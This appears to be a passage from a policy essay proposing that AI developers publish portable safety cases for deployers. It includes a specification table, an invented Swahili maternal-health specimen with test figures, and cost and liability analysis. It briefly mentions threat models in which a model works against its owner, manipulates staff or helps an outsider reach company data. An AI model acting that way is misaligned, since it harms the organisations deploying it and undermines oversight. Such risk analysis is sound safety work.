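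### What Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend

In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommended that developers supply component safety cases with frontier models, following the example of the rail, car and electronics standards. Developers would state the conditions under which a claim holds and what the customer must do to meet them.

They also want developers to describe how a model can fail or be attacked, and how reliable it is, so that customers can judge how often they will need their own controls. RobotCorp's team had to work out the dangers for itself. It overlooked the risks that the AI might manipulate staff or help an outsider reach company data until it compared its safety case with British guidance on malicious employees.

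Finally, they recommend that developers publish the results of capability tests in a form that helps customers judge how capable an opponent their controls must stop. Developers should also tie the results to an identified configuration, so that customers know when a change has made the results obsolete.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues exaggerate when they say that suppliers provide such documents in "every other safety-critical market", since NHS organisations often have no manufacturer's safety case on record. The recommendations also come from a trial about a model that might work against its owner, whereas the operator of a chat line mostly needs evidence about unintended errors. A safety manual for a language model would need much more detailed results than one for a valve, because a valve's failure rate depends on a few measurable conditions, while a model's can change with the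 wording of a message.

### A specification

The following specification combines these recommendations with the measurement problems that a deployer faces.

| Part | What the developer would supply | Why a deployer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Dated version, number of bits, host, system prompt, filters, documents and tools | Results for one configuration may not apply to another |
| Claim and harm threshold | The highest acceptable failure rate for a named kind of message | A claim about disasters does not cover one patient |
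| Conditions of use | Each assumption, with a way for the buyer to check it | Oversight and safeguards may not come with the model |
| Failure modes | The mistakes testers saw, including any that the filters also missed | The buyer can aim its own controls at them |
| Results | Messages and failures for each language, harm and configuration, and who wrote and graded them | The buyer can apply its own mix of users |
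| Untested settings | A list, with reasons | A blank could otherwise pass for a good result |
| Acceptance test | Instructions, a pass mark and the chance of a wrong verdict | The buyer can check whether the results roughly apply |
| Changes and expiry | A notice period and an end date | An old result may describe a model that no longer exists |

Developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has already given them similar advice about reporting results. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It recommends reporting results by language, dialect or script, by type of harm and by method of provoking the model, along with how often graders disagreed, instead of a single score. It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately.

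The harm threshold has to be low enough to be useful to a clinic. The developer can set one for the model's replies, but it cannot promise that no patient will die, because that also depends on roads, staff and medicines. For example, it could claim that fewer than 1% of messages describing a danger sign get a reply that fails to send the woman for care. The deployer can then estimate the most failures it should expect by multiplying this rate by the number of such messages it expects.

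The acceptance test can be short because it only has to reveal whether the developer's figure is badly wrong for the deployer's users. Suppose the developer claims a failure rate of 1% or less. The deployer writes 60 new messages and rejects the model if it fails on three or more. A model with a 1% failure rate would pass this test 98% of the time, while one with a 10% failure rate would pass only 5% of the time. Reading the replies would take about two hours. The test cannot replace the developer's much larger one because it would often miss smaller discrepancies. A model with a 5% failure rate, for example, would still pass 42% of the time.

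### A specimen for the chat line

In this specimen for the hypothetical chat line, the model and all the figures are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Model A, version of 1 November 2026, at 16 bits on the developer's API; published maternal-health system prompt; filters on; no documents or tools |
| Claim | Fewer than 1% of Swahili messages describing a danger sign in pregnancy get a reply that fails to send the woman to a clinic |
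| Conditions of use | The firm does not alter the system prompt; a person answers any mention of self-harm within 15 minutes; users can reach a clinic within two hours |
| Failure modes | Misses bleeding when the woman uses a euphemism; sometimes advises waiting until morning |
| Untested settings | Compressed copies, other hosts, voice messages, added leaflets, and Swahili mixed with other local languages |
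| Acceptance test | 60 new danger-sign messages from local midwives; reject at three failures |
| Changes and expiry | 90 days' notice of planned changes; expires on 1 November 2027, or earlier if the configuration changes |

Midwives in Kenya and Tanzania wrote the Swahili messages, and two of them graded every reply. The final column gives the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate.

| Test | Messages | Failures | Upper bound |
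|---|---|---|---|
| Danger signs, Swahili | 1,000 | 4 | 0.9% |
| Danger signs, English | 1,000 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Hints of self-harm, Swahili | 300 | 6 | 3.9% |
| Harmless questions refused, Swahili | 500 | 10 | 3.4% |

The health service could learn a lot from this in an afternoon. If the software firm planned to add the ministry's leaflets or rent a cheaper, compressed copy of the model, the results would not cover the firm's product. The firm would have to drop the plan or test the new version.

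One of the conditions is also a problem because many of the women live more than two hours from a clinic. The service could arrange transport, have a midwife handle messages from remote villages, or limit the chat line to women who live closer. The developer makes no claim about self-harm, so the service would have to decide whether a failure rate that might be as high as 3.9% is acceptable. These decisions are still hard, but the service could not have identified them from a single score for health questions.

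### Too many settings

A developer could object that nobody can test every setting. Twenty languages, ten harms and five configurations make 1,000 combinations. If each needed 299 messages, someone would have to read 299,000 replies, which would take about 10,000 hours at two minutes each. A leading developer could pay for that, but testing 7,000 languages the same way would take about 3.5 million hours for every version of the model.

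The Frontier Model Forum suggests dividing languages into tiers. Developers would test dangerous capabilities fully in a set of priority languages and more briefly in others, and set a minimum safety standard for low-resource languages. Tests of deliberate attacks would cover more languages, because an attacker can choose any language. Developers could also limit the number of uses they test. Ziosi and colleagues describe "use-case profiles", which the US standards agency NIST proposes for sectors such as finance and healthcare. A developer might begin with a few profiles and list all other uses as untested.

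This answers the objection for Swahili, which has many speakers, but not for a less widely spoken language such as Igala. A deployer serving Igala speakers would learn only that the safety case did not apply to its users. That is better than a misleading average, but it doesn't help the deployer choose a model.

A large set of tests also produces some lucky passes. If the model failed 1% of the time in all 1,000 combinations, about 50 of the 299-message tests would show no failures. A deployer whose language was among those 50 would see an unusually good result, which is another reason to run the acceptance test.

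### Secret test items and legal liability

Some test questions are dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum warns that questions about weapons can contain details an attacker could use, and that sharing them with translators, translation services and annotation platforms makes leaks more likely. Export-control laws may also restrict who can read them. The Forum proposes publishing the method and overall results but keeping sensitive questions private.

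Messages about headaches and bleeding carry no such danger, so the need for secrecy doesn't justify withholding the results on them. The developer should still keep most of the messages out of training data, but deployers could read a sample, and an auditor or national institute could inspect the rest.

Liability is harder to dismiss. A developer that publishes a 0.4% failure rate for danger signs admits that it expects some women to get dangerous advice, and a bereaved family's lawyer could quote the figure in court. But suppliers of industrial valves also publish failure rates, and a clear list of conditions can protect a supplier by showing which risks the buyer agreed to manage. It is uncertain how courts would treat such a document for a language model, and their rulings may well differ between countries.

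Developers could also abuse the conditions. A developer might require a doctor to check every reply, knowing that few customers could afford it, and then blame the customer for any harm. The specification could discourage this by allowing only conditions that the buyer can check and that were in place during the developer's tests. But no specification can make a developer publish a figure that its lawyers want to withhold, so the objection still holds where neither the law nor a large customer requires disclosure.

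### Models that last ten weeks

Railway equipment can stay in service for decades, and the CRR requires the equipment's documents to be kept for its service life plus at least five years. By contrast, Anthropic announced the successor to Fable 5.1 after ten weeks. If the Swahili tests took six weeks, deployers would have the results for only four weeks before a newer model appeared.

For the next version, however, the developer could keep the list of harms, the format and most of the private messages, and would need only new replies and new grades. Two graders would need about 190 hours in total to grade replies to the specimen's 2,800 messages. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends regularly renewing test items, because old ones may leak into training data.

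Deployers would also need the old version to stay available while they tested the new one. RobotCorp's safety case covered three months, and if the team had moved to a new version of Gemini, the coding agent would have lost its permission to add code until the team had checked it again. A clinic could follow the same rule only if the developer gave it enough time to do the checks before withdrawing the old version. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, with the developer reporting the change and repeating the affected tests afterwards. Frequent new versions therefore make a portable safety case more work, but it remains possible if developers keep dated versions running.

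### False confidence

A well-organised safety case can make people less careful. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a decision, and Feakins and colleagues warn that frontier AI developers could end up producing these. They cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" (they distort what people believe) and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. They also cite Bowen and colleagues, who complain that a developer needs only one compelling safety case before "testing can stop".

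Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks from the start of development until the system is retired, so testing continues after release. This is a fair description of good practice, but real practice can fall far short of it, as it did where some NHS files contained barely altered templates.

Feakins and colleagues might also dislike parts of this specification. They object to AI researchers dividing the safety case into stages, such as one for the first phase of training, because this can hide how the stages affect one another. They also oppose turning safety cases into rigid standards. The three levels in rail signalling partly address the first concern, since someone must still assess the whole system in its place of use. The second concern remains, because a fixed template could encourage a developer to fill in eight boxes and ignore a danger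 that fits none of them.

Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing each safety case alongside a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. According to Feakins and colleagues, the UK's Ministry of Defence and other authorities considered and rejected risk cases. The acceptance test may be a more practical safeguard, because its results can contradict the safety case. For example, a health official would find it hard to dismiss three dangerous replies to messages that the district's own midwives wrote.

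A pass could also create false confidence, given how often a model with a 5% failure rate would pass. An official in a hurry may read the claim and skip the part about untested settings. This is the hardest objection to answer, because it depends more on how people use the document than on what the developer puts in it.

### What the New Delhi commitments promise

The leading developers have promised more testing across languages. At the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*.

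Under the first of the two commitments, companies will provide anonymised, aggregated data about how people use AI, as IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* reported. The data is meant to inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity. If companies broke it down by language and topic, it could also help testers estimate the mix of messages a health service should expect.

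The second commitment is on evaluation. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes the Indian ministry's description of it as "efforts to ensure effectiveness" across languages, cultures and real uses. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had made enough effort.

Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the commitment but point out that it is not binding and could become a box-checking exercise. They want independent testers, and they want companies to publish detailed results periodically. They also argue for tests of particular uses. If a service gives advice on reproductive health in Tagalog, testers should ask about that subject and take account of conditions in the Philippines, instead of testing Tagalog in general. A company could honour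 the commitment by running a general Swahili test and still not learn how well the model answers questions about danger signs in pregnancy.

Nearly ten months later, there is no clear public record of what the signatories have delivered. The Frontier Model Forum cited the commitments in July as a sign that the industry recognises the gap. Its brief gives advice but no new results for any model. The companies may have done more testing in private. That might improve their models, but a deployer could not use the results in its own safety case.

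### Who would pay for small languages

Covering one subject in one language would take less than half of a full-time job in the first year. Writing the specimen's 1,800 Swahili messages would take about 150 hours at five minutes each. Two people could grade the replies in 120 hours of combined work, and repeating this for five new versions a year would bring the total to 750 hours. Fifty languages would need about 22 people, plus managers and computing. It may be harder to find enough people who know both the language and the subject, a shortage the Frontier Model Forum also describes for weapons tests.

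Developers could afford this, but customers who speak a small language bring in little revenue, and each developer would benefit if a competitor paid for the messages. Deployers are no better placed to pay. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, argues that when organisations collect language data for a single use, their costly work rarely helps anyone else. A shared fund would suit both developers and deployers better.

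Such a fund could grow out of a coalition that the Gates Foundation announced in September 2026. *Five-year goal to help 3bn people use AI in their own language* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the coalition's 60 signatories want an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages to be able to use AI in their own language within five years. They plan to build shared data and develop benchmarks that track progress. Their joint statement, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* (Gates Foundation), also calls for making sure that developers use the benchmarks.

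The Gates Foundation warned that a model might translate a Malawian woman's statement that her water had broken as "thrown away water", according to Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*. The coalition's members include Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation. A secretariat will track each member's promises, but the coalition was still working out its governance when it launched.

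None of the money announced so far is specifically for safety tests. The Gates Foundation has committed $1 billion to AI projects in health, education and farming. It also has a four-year, $200 million partnership with Anthropic that includes language as one area of focus (Reuters, *Anthropic, Gates Foundation launch $200 million partnership for AI in health, education*, 2026). Anthropic's half is staff support and credits for using Claude. The credits could pay for generating thousands of Swahili replies, but someone would still have to pay midwives to write the messages and judge the replies.

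Governments may not soon fund the tests that deployers cannot run themselves. *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI* (Pollard, 2026) reports that 26 of the 34 wealthiest countries cut development aid last year. A large funder could still use its influence as a customer. For example, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI have a $50 million agreement to support 1,000 African clinics and communities with AI by 2028. Before those clinics rely on a model, the foundation could ask OpenAI for the model's failure rates in the patients' languages, and it could pay local health workers to run the acceptance tests.
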